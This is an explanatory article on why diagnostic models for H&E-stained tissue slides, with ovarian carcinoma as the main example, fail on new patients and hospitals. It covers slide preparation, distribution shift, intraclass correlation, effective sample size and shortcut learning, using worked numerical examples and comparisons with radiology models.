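# Between-patient variation in stained tissue slides and the failure of diagnostic models on new patients

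## How tissue slides reach a diagnostic model, and what changes with new patients

Computational pathology uses computer models to analyse images of tissue. Most cancer diagnoses rely on a section of tumour a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, mounted on glass and stained with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin colours most of the rest pink. A scanner turns this H&E slide, as pathologists call it, into a whole slide image, often of several billion pixels, and a model trained on earlier cases assigns the image a diagnosis.

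These models often do worse on patients who were not among the training cases, and on patients from hospitals that supplied no training cases. Tumours with the same diagnosis look different from one patient to the next, and laboratories differ in how they prepare slides. The two causes are hard to separate because slides from a new hospital always come from new patients too.

Ovarian carcinoma, cancer of the epithelial (lining) cells of the ovary and fallopian tube, shows both. It makes up about 90% of ovarian cancer. In *A comprehensive evaluation of histopathology foundation models for ovarian cancer subtype classification*, Breen, Allen and colleagues (2025) cite 324,000 new cases of ovarian cancer and 207,000 deaths from it worldwide each year. They trained their own diagnostic models on 1,864 slides from 434 patients of Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England.

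### The five histotypes

Pathologists divide ovarian carcinoma into five main histotypes based on how the tumour looks under the microscope. The histotypes also differ in risk factors, genetics and response to treatment, according to the UK Royal College of Pathologists' reporting standard, *Dataset for histopathological reporting of carcinomas and borderline tumours of the ovaries* (Vroobel, Wong and Arora, 2026). Treatment rules therefore depend on the histotype, as in the European Society of Gynaecological Oncology's *Ovarian Cancer Pocket Guidelines* (2024).

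| Histotype | Share, from Breen and colleagues | Typical appearance | Some consequences for treatment, from ESGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade serous | 70% | Nuclei that vary more than threefold in size; many dividing cells | PARP inhibitors (drugs that block DNA repair) after chemotherapy, if the tumour has a BRCA mutation or an unstable genome |
| Endometrioid | 11% | Glands like those of womb-lining cancer, sometimes with solid or skin-like areas | If high-grade: chemotherapy even at stage I–II; PARP inhibitors on the same terms as high-grade serous |
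| Clear cell | 10% | Cells with clear cytoplasm; always high-grade | Chemotherapy optional at stage IA or IB, recommended from stage IC2 |
| Low-grade serous | 5% | Mildly abnormal nuclei; few dividing cells | Hormone-blocking therapy an option after chemotherapy; trametinib an option at relapse |
| Mucinous | 4% | Mucus-producing cells; very varied within one tumour | Chemotherapy for high-risk tumours at stage I–II |

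The shares are approximate, and Vroobel and colleagues put high-grade serous carcinoma above 75%.

ESGO treats low-grade and high-grade serous cancer as separate tumours, not as two grades of one disease, as their names suggest. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2025), gave accelerated approval to the combination of avutometinib and defactinib for adults with recurrent, KRAS-mutated low-grade serous cancer who had already had systemic therapy. If a pathologist mislabelled such a patient's tumour as high-grade, the patient would fall outside that approval and could miss out on the treatment.

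Breen and colleagues report that pathologists agree on the diagnosis from a single H&E slide only about 80% of the time. In doubtful cases, pathologists order antibody stains that mark particular proteins (immunohistochemistry) or ask a specialist. A model restricted to one H&E slide doesn't have this additional evidence.

### From surgery to scan

Some of the variation exists before the operation. Chemotherapy given before surgery to shrink the tumour can change its appearance so much that the pathologist may need the pre-treatment biopsy to identify the histotype. In the Leeds training set, 452 slides came from operations after chemotherapy. A tumour's appearance also varies with its mutations. Vroobel and colleagues note that high-grade serous tumours with BRCA mutations more often grow in solid or gland-like patterns, with dense immune cells and dead tissue, and that a pathologist can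 mistake them for another histotype. These are differences between patients, but how common they are also depends on the hospital, since one that gives chemotherapy first to more of its patients will produce more slides of treated tumour.

The tumour then goes into formalin, a fixative that halts decay. Formalin takes time to soak in, so Vroobel and colleagues advise laboratories to slice a mass where necessary, leave it to fix, and check that the container is large enough. Tumour size varies between patients, and slicing and fixing time vary between laboratories. GM Cancer's *2025 Histopathology MDT Guidelines for Gynaecological Cancers*, written for Greater Manchester, recommend biopsies for one set of antibody tests in womb cancer because blocks from large surgical specimens often stain poorly. H&E is a different stain, but *Staining normalization in histopathology*, a comparison of colour-correction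 methods, lists over-fixation and under-fixation among the causes of uneven tissue appearance.

A pathologist next chooses which pieces of the tumour to keep. Vroobel and colleagues recommend at least one block of tissue per centimetre for tumours 2 cm or larger, so a 12 cm mass should yield at least twelve blocks. Ovarian tumours are often heterogeneous, and two blocks from one patient can look quite different. Dataset builders then choose among the slides. Leeds contributed an average of about four slides per patient, whereas the Transcanadian Study, a collection that Breen and colleagues used for testing, had a single representative slide per patient.

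Technicians embed each piece in paraffin wax to make it firm enough to cut. The embedding medium and its temperature differ between laboratories. Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis*, found that image analysis was less accurate with older paraffin blocks and older stained slides. Ages can vary even within one hospital's archive, such as the one at Leeds, which has patients from 2008 to 2022.

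A technician cuts sections from the block with a microtome, a slicing machine. Laboratories set their own thickness, usually between 2 and 5 µm (thousandths of a millimetre). In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut 16 blocks of normal-looking thyroid tissue at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm, using one technician, one microtome, one staining batch and one scanner. Thicker sections were darker and had more contrast. The measured area of the nuclei also grew with thickness up to 4 µm, probably because a thicker section is more likely to contain the widest part of a nucleus. Pathologists use the size of nuclei to judge how abnormal a tumour is, so a cutting setting can alter a measurement used in diagnosis even when the patient's tissue is the same.

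Staining takes more than a dozen baths. Xylene dissolves the wax, increasingly dilute alcohol brings water back into the tissue, and the two dyes follow, with rinses between them. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) measured stain uptake using a dye-absorbing film fixed to glass slides. Uptake rose linearly with staining time from 15 seconds to six minutes. They then put film slides through three staining machines of the same model, in one laboratory with one protocol. Uptake within a machine varied by 6 to 9% in a single run and by 23 to 30% over five working days (the standard deviation as a share of the mean).

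Measurements on film probably exaggerate how much the colour of stained tissue varies. When Dunn and colleagues stained film and liver tissue side by side, the colour of the film varied by 6 to 14% and that of the liver by 2 to 4%. Even so, if technicians in one laboratory stain all of a patient's slides on the same day, drift in the staining from Monday to Friday will look like a difference between patients.

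*Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* describes other causes of uneven staining, including dyes that degrade in storage and pathologists' preferences for more of one dye or the other. Laboratories have no universally accepted objective standard for a good H&E stain.

Scanning is the last step, and scanners differ in colour, resolution, focus and file compression. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how models cope with unfamiliar data, shows the same slides from two scanners in visibly different colours. The patient also has some influence on the scan, since thick or folded tissue is harder to focus on.

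### From patches to one diagnosis

A 15 mm square of tissue scanned at 0.25 µm per pixel gives an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels, which is too large for ordinary image networks. Breen and colleagues, whose method is typical, discarded the blank glass, cut the tissue into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and shrank each square to 256 by 256. Each of these patches is about a quarter of a millimetre across, so the 15 mm square would produce roughly 3,400 of them. They cut slides scanned at half the magnification into squares of 512 by 512 pixels, so that every patch showed the same area of tissue. This removes differences in scale between scanners but leaves differences in colour and sharpness.

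A network called an encoder then converts each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. The embeddings in the Leeds comparison contained between 384 and 2,560 numbers. The encoder is frozen, meaning its settings stay fixed while the researchers train the rest of the model, because training everything together on images this large is impractical.

The remaining step is to get from thousands of embeddings to one diagnosis. Most researchers use attention-based multiple instance learning, in which a small trainable network gives every patch a weight between 0 and 1. If the embeddings of a slide's patches are h₁, h₂, … hₙ and the weights are a₁, a₂, … aₙ, which add up to 1, the embedding of the whole slide is

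z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

A final layer turns z into one score for each histotype, and the histotype with the highest score is the diagnosis. Training adjusts the weights and the final layer together, using only the diagnosis of each slide, so nobody has to mark by hand which patches contain tumour.

A weighted average largely smooths out oddities in single patches, but not a change that affects the whole slide. If a section is too dark, all of its embeddings tend to shift in the same direction, and z shifts with them.

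"Pre-trained" can describe three different things in this field. The oldest kind of encoder was trained to sort ImageNet, a set of about 1.4 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, and its training included no tissue. Pathology foundation models are encoders trained on slides without diagnostic labels, by methods such as teaching the network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one patch. UNI was trained on about 100,000 slides and Virchow2 on more than 3 million. Neither kind of encoder can identify a histotype until someone trains a classifier on labelled slides. A finished diagnostic classifier is also "pre-trained" for a hospital that installs it, but its training already includes labelled slides, which came from other patients. A classifier can use a foundation model trained on millions of slides and still have learned low-grade serous carcinoma from only 21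 women, as at Leeds.

### Known patients, new patients, new hospitals

Researchers who report that a model works on "unseen" data may have run any of three tests.

The easiest test uses new patches from patients already in the training set. The researcher pools and shuffles the patches from all patients, trains the model on most of them and tests it on the rest. Each test patch then has neighbours in the training set from the same tumour, cut at the same thickness and stained in the same bath. A model can do well by matching a patch to its patient, whose diagnosis it has already learned. Splitting by slide instead of by patch leaves much of the problem when patients have several slides each.

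Testing on new patients at a known hospital removes that route. Breen and colleagues kept all of a patient's slides on the same side of every split, and also set aside 100 slides from 30 further Leeds patients. The tumours in such a test are new but the laboratory and its procedures are largely the same, so a model that fails it has trouble with differences between patients or with changes over time within the laboratory.

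External validation uses new patients at a new hospital. Breen and colleagues used two external sets, one of 80 patients from the Transcanadian Study and one of 513 slides from the OCEAN Challenge, a public dataset from many laboratories. The best Leeds model scored higher on the Canadian slides than on new patients from its own hospital, so external slides are not always harder. The Canadian slides were unusually clean, and none came from patients who had already had chemotherapy.

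A test set may not be fully external when a classifier uses a foundation model as its encoder. Several foundation models were trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American archive. If a classifier is tested on slides from that archive, its encoder may already have been trained on those patients' slides, though without their diagnoses, even if the classifier itself was not.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

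Statisticians describe what changes between two hospitals with probability distributions. Let X be the image and Y the diagnosis. A dataset is a sample from their joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. Jahanifar and colleagues classify shifts by which factor has changed.

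Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of images. If a hospital rescans the same ovarian slides on a new scanner, all the colours may change, but the patients' diagnoses stay the same. Most research on shift in pathology concerns this kind.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each diagnosis. Suppose a slide has features that are three times as common in low-grade as in high-grade serous carcinoma. The Leeds training set had 1,266 high-grade slides and 92 low-grade ones, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1. At those frequencies, the slide is still between four and five times as likely to be high-grade. At a referral centre with equal numbers of both, the same slide is three times as likely to be low-grade. Breen and colleagues gave rare histotypes extra weight in training, which suits a test set with equal numbers of each histotype. In an ordinary clinic, where low-grade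 tumours are rare, this weighting could produce too many low-grade diagnoses.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each diagnosis given an image. In 2020 the World Health Organization dropped seromucinous carcinoma from its classification, and pathologists now assign most of those tumours to the endometrioid or low-grade serous type. Many tumours once reported as a mixture of high-grade serous and clear cell or endometrioid carcinoma now count as high-grade serous alone. The old labels on archived slides of these tumours are wrong under the current rules, even though the slides are unchanged. At Leeds, a histopathologist rechecked every diagnosis and removed the cases with discrepancies, which guards against outdated labels but probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

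Jahanifar and colleagues add class-conditional shift, in which one diagnosis changes in appearance but the others do not, as would happen if only the high-grade serous patients at a hospital had received chemotherapy before surgery. They acknowledge that real data rarely fit a single category. For example, the OCEAN slides came from many laboratories, and high-grade serous carcinoma made up 42% of them, compared with 68% of the Leeds training slides. Breen and colleagues also had no information on how the OCEAN diagnoses had been made. A lower score on OCEAN could therefore come from the stain, the mix of histotypes or the labels, and the score alone is not enough to identify which.

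## Theory: why many patches can amount to few patients

A training set of 20,000 patches from 20 patients contains only 20 tumours. Statisticians dealt with the same problem long before digital pathology, for example in trials that enrolled many patients from each of a few doctors. Their formulas can be used to estimate roughly how many independent samples the 20,000 patches amount to.

### The parts of one measurement

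Take one number measured on every patch, such as the average size of the nuclei, and two diagnoses, low-grade and high-grade serous carcinoma. Suppose that each measurement x is a sum of four parts:

x = μ + h + p + e

- μ is the class effect, the average for that histotype.
- h is the hospital offset, which is the same for every patch from one hospital. A laboratory that cuts thicker sections, for instance, may get larger measured nuclei.
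- p is the patient offset. It varies between patients but is the same for all of one patient's patches.
- e is patch noise, which varies from patch to patch within a patient.

Wang and Harhay (2021), in *A comparative study of R functions for clustered data analysis*, give the standard version of this model, which has one level of grouping and so no separate hospital term. They assume that the group offsets and the noise are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero.

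The numbers in this example are invented. Low-grade tumours average −1 and high-grade tumours +1, so the class means are 2 apart. The standard deviation is 0.8 for the patient offset and 0.6 for the patch noise. The training hospital's offset is 0. The patient offset and patch noise are independent, so their variances add, and the total variance within one class at one hospital is 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

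In a real embedding, each number has its own offsets. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tested how much of the difference between five Korean hospitals is a constant offset. They guessed the hospital of each stomach slide from the 15 slides with the most similar embeddings and were right 91% of the time. After they subtracted each hospital's average embedding, accuracy fell to 71%. Always guessing the largest hospital would have been right 52% of the time, so the constant offset accounted for about half of the accuracy above that baseline.

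### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-patient share of the variance:

ρ = patient variance / (patient variance + patch variance) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64

ρ is also the correlation between two patches from the same patient, because the patient offset is the only random part they share. At ρ = 0, two patches from one patient are no more alike than patches from two patients with the same diagnosis, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. Real patches from one slide do resemble each other. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) found that embeddings depended much more on the slide than on the disease.

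Now suppose a researcher estimates the average nuclear size for one class from n patients with m patches each, N = nm patches in all. If the patches were independent, the variance of this average would be s²/N, where s² is the variance of a single patch. But each patch has m − 1 companions from the same patient, and its covariance with each of them is ρs². Adding these covariances gives

variance of the average = (s²/N) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

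The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing the number of patches by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent patches that would estimate the average equally well:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 patients and 1,000 patches each, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.64 = 640.36. The 20,000 patches are therefore equivalent to about 31 independent ones (20,000 / 640.36).

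Cutting more patches from the same slides barely changes this number. The denominator equals (1 − ρ) + mρ, which is at least mρ, so the effective sample size cannot exceed nm/(mρ) = n/ρ, the number of patients divided by ρ. Here the limit is 20/0.64 = 31.25. It is higher than 20 because the effective sample size counts independent patches, each a single patch from a new patient with all its patch noise, whereas averaging 1,000 patches from one patient removes nearly all of that noise.

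| Patients | Patches per patient | Total patches | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 31.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 59.2 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 patches per patient adds the equivalent of fewer than two independent patches, whereas doubling the number of patients doubles the effective sample size. Unequal numbers of patches reduce the effective sample size further if every patch counts equally, because patients with large tumours then dominate the average. If the number of patches per patient averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the 20,000 patches are equivalent to about 25 independent ones.

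Even a small ρ matters when groups are large. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe a study of doctors' advice on condom use that had four doctors with 32 patients each. At a ρ of only 0.017, the 128 patients provided as much information as 84 independent patients, and the chance of detecting the expected effect was 61% instead of the planned 80%. To reach 80% with four doctors, the study would have needed almost 80 patients per doctor, or 320 in all, whereas with 16 doctors, ten patients each would have been enough.

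Sometimes no number of extra observations per cluster is enough. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a breastfeeding trial with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. To detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, a trial of independent women would need 385 per arm. If ρ were 0.07, matching that sample would take at least 385 × 0.07, or 27, teams per arm. With 20 teams, the trial could not provide as much information as 385 independent women per arm, however many women each team recruited.

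### Why the diagnosis is a between-patient question

How grouping affects precision depends on what the researcher compares. Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Clustered Data*, measured many neurons in each of a small number of mice, with a ρ of 0.2. They first looked at a fatty-acid treatment, which each mouse as a whole either received or did not. When they treated every neuron as independent, the standard error of the treatment effect was 1.90 and the result was close to significance (p = 0.099). When they allowed for differences between mice, the standard error rose to 5.04 and the result was no longer close to significance (p = 0.756).

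They also switched off a gene in some neurons of each mouse but not in others. Here the estimate barely depended on the method, because the treated and untreated neurons came from the same mouse, so its offset cancelled out.

A histotype resembles the fatty-acid treatment in that it normally applies to the whole tumour, so no patient supplies both low-grade and high-grade patches. If all of one patient's nuclei are large, determining whether the cause is the histotype or that patient's offset requires data from other patients. Telling tumour from normal tissue on the same slide is more like the gene experiment, and extra patches from one patient can help much more with that task.

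Statisticians usually handle grouped data with mixed-effects models, which explicitly estimate the variances between and within groups. Smith, Hermsen and colleagues (2020), in *Developing image analysis pipelines of whole-slide images*, explain that deep learning does not use these models because the variances are hard to estimate when training on small batches of data. Researchers instead use multiple instance learning, which avoids counting 1,000 patches as 1,000 separate diagnoses but does not add patients.

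### Accuracy on known patients, new patients and a new hospital

Suppose a classifier labels a patch high-grade if its measurement is above 0, the midpoint between the two class means. Its accuracy depends on how many standard deviations each class mean is from that threshold. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

If the patient's offset is known, the classifier can subtract it, leaving only patch noise. Each class mean is 1 unit from the threshold and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the accuracy is Φ(1/0.6) = Φ(1.67), or about 95%. Something similar can happen when patches from the same patient are in both the training and test sets, and a network that matches patches to patients could do even better.

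When the patient is new, the offset is unknown and adds to the spread. The standard deviation is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and the accuracy falls to Φ(1/1), or about 84%.

**The patches come from a new hospital with an offset of 1.** All measurements rise by 1, which moves the low-grade mean to 0 and the high-grade mean to 2, while the threshold stays at 0. The model now misclassifies half of the low-grade patches and correctly classifies Φ(2/1), or 98%, of the high-grade patches. The balanced accuracy is (50% + 98%) / 2, or about 74%.

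| Test | Low-grade patches correct | High-grade patches correct | Balanced accuracy for single patches | Balanced accuracy for whole patients, averaging 1,000 patches each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known offset | 95% | 95% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| New patient, same hospital | 84% | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| New patient, new hospital | 50% | 98% | 74% | 75% |

The last column of the table is closer to how a slide-level model works. Averaging removes patch noise but leaves the patient offset, so accuracy on new patients rises only to Φ(1/0.8), or 89%. The other 11% have offsets large enough to put their averages on the wrong side of the threshold, and more patches from them would only make the wrong answer more certain. At the new hospital, averaging raises accuracy by about one percentage point.

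Ordinary accuracy could hide the failure at the new hospital. If high-grade tumours outnumbered low-grade ones by nearly 14 to 1, as among the Leeds training slides, the model would classify 94% of patches correctly while misclassifying half of the low-grade patches. If the offset were −1 instead, the errors would fall on the high-grade tumours and ordinary accuracy would be 53%. Balanced accuracy is 74% in both cases.

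The new hospital's slides still contain the information needed to tell the histotypes apart, since moving the threshold from 0 to 1 would restore accuracy to 84%. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A constant shift doesn't change the ranking within a hospital, so in this example the AUC would be 0.92 at both hospitals. A model can therefore keep a good AUC at a new hospital while its diagnoses, which depend on a fixed threshold, get much worse.

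### What a small number of patients does to training

The fall from 95% to 84% applies to a classifier with exactly the right threshold for its own hospital, but a real classifier has to estimate the threshold. With ten training patients of each histotype, the estimated midpoint has a standard error of 0.18, which lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. So 20 training patients are nearly enough for a classifier that uses one measurement, and the main problem is the variation among the patients to be diagnosed.

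Chance differences matter more for embeddings because they have so many measurements. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 numbers that are all unrelated to the histotype, with the same patient and patch variances as before. The average of each number will differ between the ten low-grade and ten high-grade patients by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.64 / 10), or about 0.36. Around 47 of the 1,024 numbers would differ by more than 0.72, which is over a third of the real difference in nuclear size. A network trained on the 20 patients could rely on many of these chance differences, and extra patches from the same patients would show them too. If the 20,000 patches really were independent, the standard deviation of the chance differences would be only 0.014.

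Experiments outside pathology also suggest that the number of sources matters separately from the amount of data. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) concerns models trained on data held by many separate owners, called clients. The researchers kept the total amount of data fixed but spread it across different numbers of clients, from 5% of them with 128 examples each to 80% with eight each. They concluded that the diversity of clients was important in its own right. They call the difference in performance between training clients and other clients the participation gap. In the worked example, the corresponding gap between known and new patients is 11 percentage points per patch.

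Hospitals form another level of grouping. If H hospitals each contribute n patients with m patches, the variance of an overall average is

(hospital variance / H) + (patient variance / Hn) + (patch variance / Hnm)

Adding patches reduces only the last term, while adding patients reduces the last two. With a single training hospital, the hospital variance is not reduced, however many patients that hospital supplies. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, analyse the same kind of nested model with any number of levels, and note that the top levels matter most because they affect the largest blocks of data.

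### How a shortcut arises

The hospital offset causes problems when the classifier is used at a new hospital. It can also cause problems during training if some hospitals contribute mostly one diagnosis.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with Camelyon17, a set of lymph node images from breast cancer patients. Images from one hospital have a pink cast, and those from another are more purple. If the first hospital mainly did screening and the second mainly treated cancer, a model could use colour to predict cancer.

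The ovarian example can show how strong the incentive to use colour is. Suppose hospital A supplies 90% of the low-grade patches and 10% of the high-grade ones, hospital B supplies the rest, and the two histotypes are equally common overall. Suppose also that the hospital affects a slide's colour but not its measured nuclear size. A rule using only colour would be right 90% of the time on the training hospitals, compared with 84% for a rule using only nuclear size.

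The most accurate rule combines the two. It requires less evidence of high-grade cancer at hospital B and more at hospital A, so the threshold for nuclear size moves from 0 to about −1.1 at B and +1.1 at A. The rule then correctly classifies 98% of high-grade patches from B but only 46% of those from A. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives an overall accuracy of 93% for high-grade patches, and by symmetry the accuracy for low-grade patches is the same.

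| Data used for testing | Nuclear size only | Colour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients, same link between hospital and histotype | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| New patients, no link | 84% | 50% | 72% |
| New patients, link reversed | 84% | 10% | 51% |

The combined rule is the best possible one for the training hospitals, so it would outperform other rules in a test on new patients from those hospitals. Its weakness appears only where the link between colour and histotype is absent or different. Adding patches, or patients in the same proportions, cannot remove the shortcut, because more data of the same kind makes the estimate of a real but misleading pattern more precise. The researcher would have to break the link in the training data, for example by including more low-grade patients from hospital B, or correct for it.

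*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious feature, and defines shortcut learning as a predictor's reliance on the spurious one. The spurious feature adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not in deployment. Here, nuclear size is the core feature and colour is the spurious one.

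Neural networks may rely on a shortcut even more than the best rule would. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a network trained to predict labels can first fit the majority of examples using the spurious feature, which points to the right answer for them. The error on these examples then becomes so small that training on them does little to teach the network the core feature. The network may memorise the remaining examples, which would be easy with only a few low-grade patients from hospital B.

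*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a small two-layer network. The correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, while a simpler spurious feature is only correlated with the answer. During training, the spurious feature competes with and eventually suppresses the true signal. The proof covers one artificial task, but diagnosis also often depends on combinations of features, and colour is simpler than most of these combinations.

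Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested the effect on real slides of skin, breast and lung tissue. For each of four datasets, they chose two hospitals and strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides in five steps, from none to complete. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and would be 0.8 in the ovarian example. The test slides never had a link. Balanced accuracy fell across six foundation models as the link grew stronger, though it fell little for two of them on one of the breast datasets. The number of training slides stayed fixed, so a shortage of data cannot explain the decline.

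Even if an embedding reveals which hospital a slide came from, a classifier may not use that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) states that a spurious correlation can exist in the data without affecting the predictions. If every hospital supplied the same mix of diagnoses, knowing the hospital would not directly help a model predict the diagnosis, although it could still help the model correct for the hospital's offset.

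### Limits of the model

The figure of 31 patches applies to estimating an average, not to how many examples a network effectively learns from. For estimating the patch noise itself, or learning what different parts of a tumour look like, the 20,000 patches count as far more than 31. Each feature also has its own ρ, so a dataset has no single effective size. Filatrella and colleagues consider the intraclass correlation incompatible with modern theories of learning. They instead propose an upper limit on the gap between training error and error on new data, with one term for each level of grouping. Each term depends on how much the trained model would change if, say, one patient were replaced by another. The limit still distinguishes patients from patches, but does not assume that the model estimates an average.

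Real networks are also non-linear. A hospital's procedures may stretch the differences between tissues as well as shift them, or affect one histotype more than another, and then no single change of threshold will correct for the effect. Some results from simple models do carry over. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses how linear regression picks up spurious features and extends the analysis to one type of non-linear model with very many parameters. The exact figures of 95%, 84% and 74% depend on the invented variances and the assumption of normal distributions.

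Removing all differences between patients would also remove the signal for the diagnosis. In the worked example, subtracting each patient's average would cancel the class effect along with the patient offset, and accuracy would drop to 50%. Vanchhay and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.820 without correction, 0.817 after centring every slide on its own average, and 0.827 after subtracting hospital averages. Centring each slide reduced the AUC only slightly, probably because a cancer slide usually contains both tumour and normal patches, and subtracting the slide's average preserves the contrast between them.

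Subtracting a hospital's average carries a similar risk if its mix of patients is unusual. Suppose 90% of the patches at the new hospital in the example are high-grade. The hospital's average is then 1.8, of which 1 comes from the hospital itself and 0.8 from the excess of high-grade tumours. Subtracting the full 1.8 would raise balanced accuracy only from 74% to 77%, and the model would now label 42% of the high-grade patches low-grade.

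## Measurements: do slides vary more between patients than radiological images?

One common explanation for these failures is that tissue slides vary more from patient to patient than X-rays and scans do. The claim could mean several things:

- Pixel values are less standardised in slides, so the same tissue can look different from one laboratory to the next.
- Differences between patients make up a larger share of the variation in slides, which is to say that slides have a higher intraclass correlation.
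- Pathology models lose more accuracy than radiology models on new patients or at new hospitals.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a scanner could produce images with perfectly standardised pixel values that still show each person's anatomy distinctly enough for a network to recognise individuals.

### Reasons to expect more variation in slides

Computed tomography (CT) has a physical scale. The scanner measures how strongly each point in the body weakens X-rays, its attenuation μ, and converts the result to Hounsfield units:

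HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) / μ of water

Water is 0 and air about −1000 on any properly calibrated CT scanner. Tube voltage and injected contrast agents still affect the values, but a radiologist can compare the density of two livers scanned in different cities. The colours of an H&E slide have no such reference point, since they depend on dyes, staining times, section thickness and the slide scanner.

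Radiological images also share a layout. The heart, ribs and diaphragm are in roughly the same places in every frontal chest X-ray. A tissue section has no top or bottom, and a patch a quarter of a millimetre wide contains no organ or bone to use as a landmark. Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues add in *Re-identification from histopathology images* (2024) that slides differ in how much tumour they contain and in tears and folds, and that a tumour, unlike a skeleton, keeps changing as it grows. *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (2014), which describes a competition to find dividing cells, attributes most of the variability in tissue appearance to preparation and staining.

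Most of these reasons apply just as well to two slides from the same patient. The slides may come from different parts of the tumour, and one may be folded or cut thicker. Such differences add to the total variation but lower the share between patients. So slides could easily vary more than scans overall and still have a lower intraclass correlation.

### Radiology has some of the same problems

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale. Brightness depends on the machine, its receiver coils and the scanning sequence, so the same brain can have different brightness values on two machines. Ordinary chest X-rays have no common scale either, because exposure and the manufacturer's image processing affect brightness.

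Radiology models also lose accuracy at new hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

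Much of that fall reflects an inflated starting figure. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. On each hospital's X-rays separately, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than in Indiana. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

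Networks each trained at a single hospital give a fairer comparison. The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at NIH. The network trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new patients there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither scored significantly lower in Indiana than at its own hospital.

Zech and colleagues also created training sets in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Networks trained on these sets did better than a network trained on equal rates when tested on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. Using the hospital to predict pneumonia is the same kind of shortcut as using colour in the ovarian example. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, so X-rays carry hospital signatures just as slides do.

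More recent results are mixed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a network trained on NIH X-rays and tested on two other collections. Its average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on one and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the other, which probably had more accurate labels. Fixed thresholds did much worse. On the first collection, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that the network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUC for oedema stayed above 0.82. A hospital offset would have this effect, as in the worked example, where the ranking stayed the same but the threshold failed.

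Thresholds can also fail in the other direction. In the cross-dataset tests of *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), networks usually still detected most cases but raised many more false alarms. The drop in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network's design.

A model can be less accurate on new patients even within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended eleven months further into the pandemic, so changes in the disease or its treatment may have contributed.

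These losses cannot be compared directly with those of pathology models because the tasks, labels and patients all differ. Even comparisons within radiology can have the same problem. The external test set in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) consisted of 79 NIH X-rays that the organisers had screened for particular findings, and they warn against attributing the gap between internal and external scores to the hospital alone.

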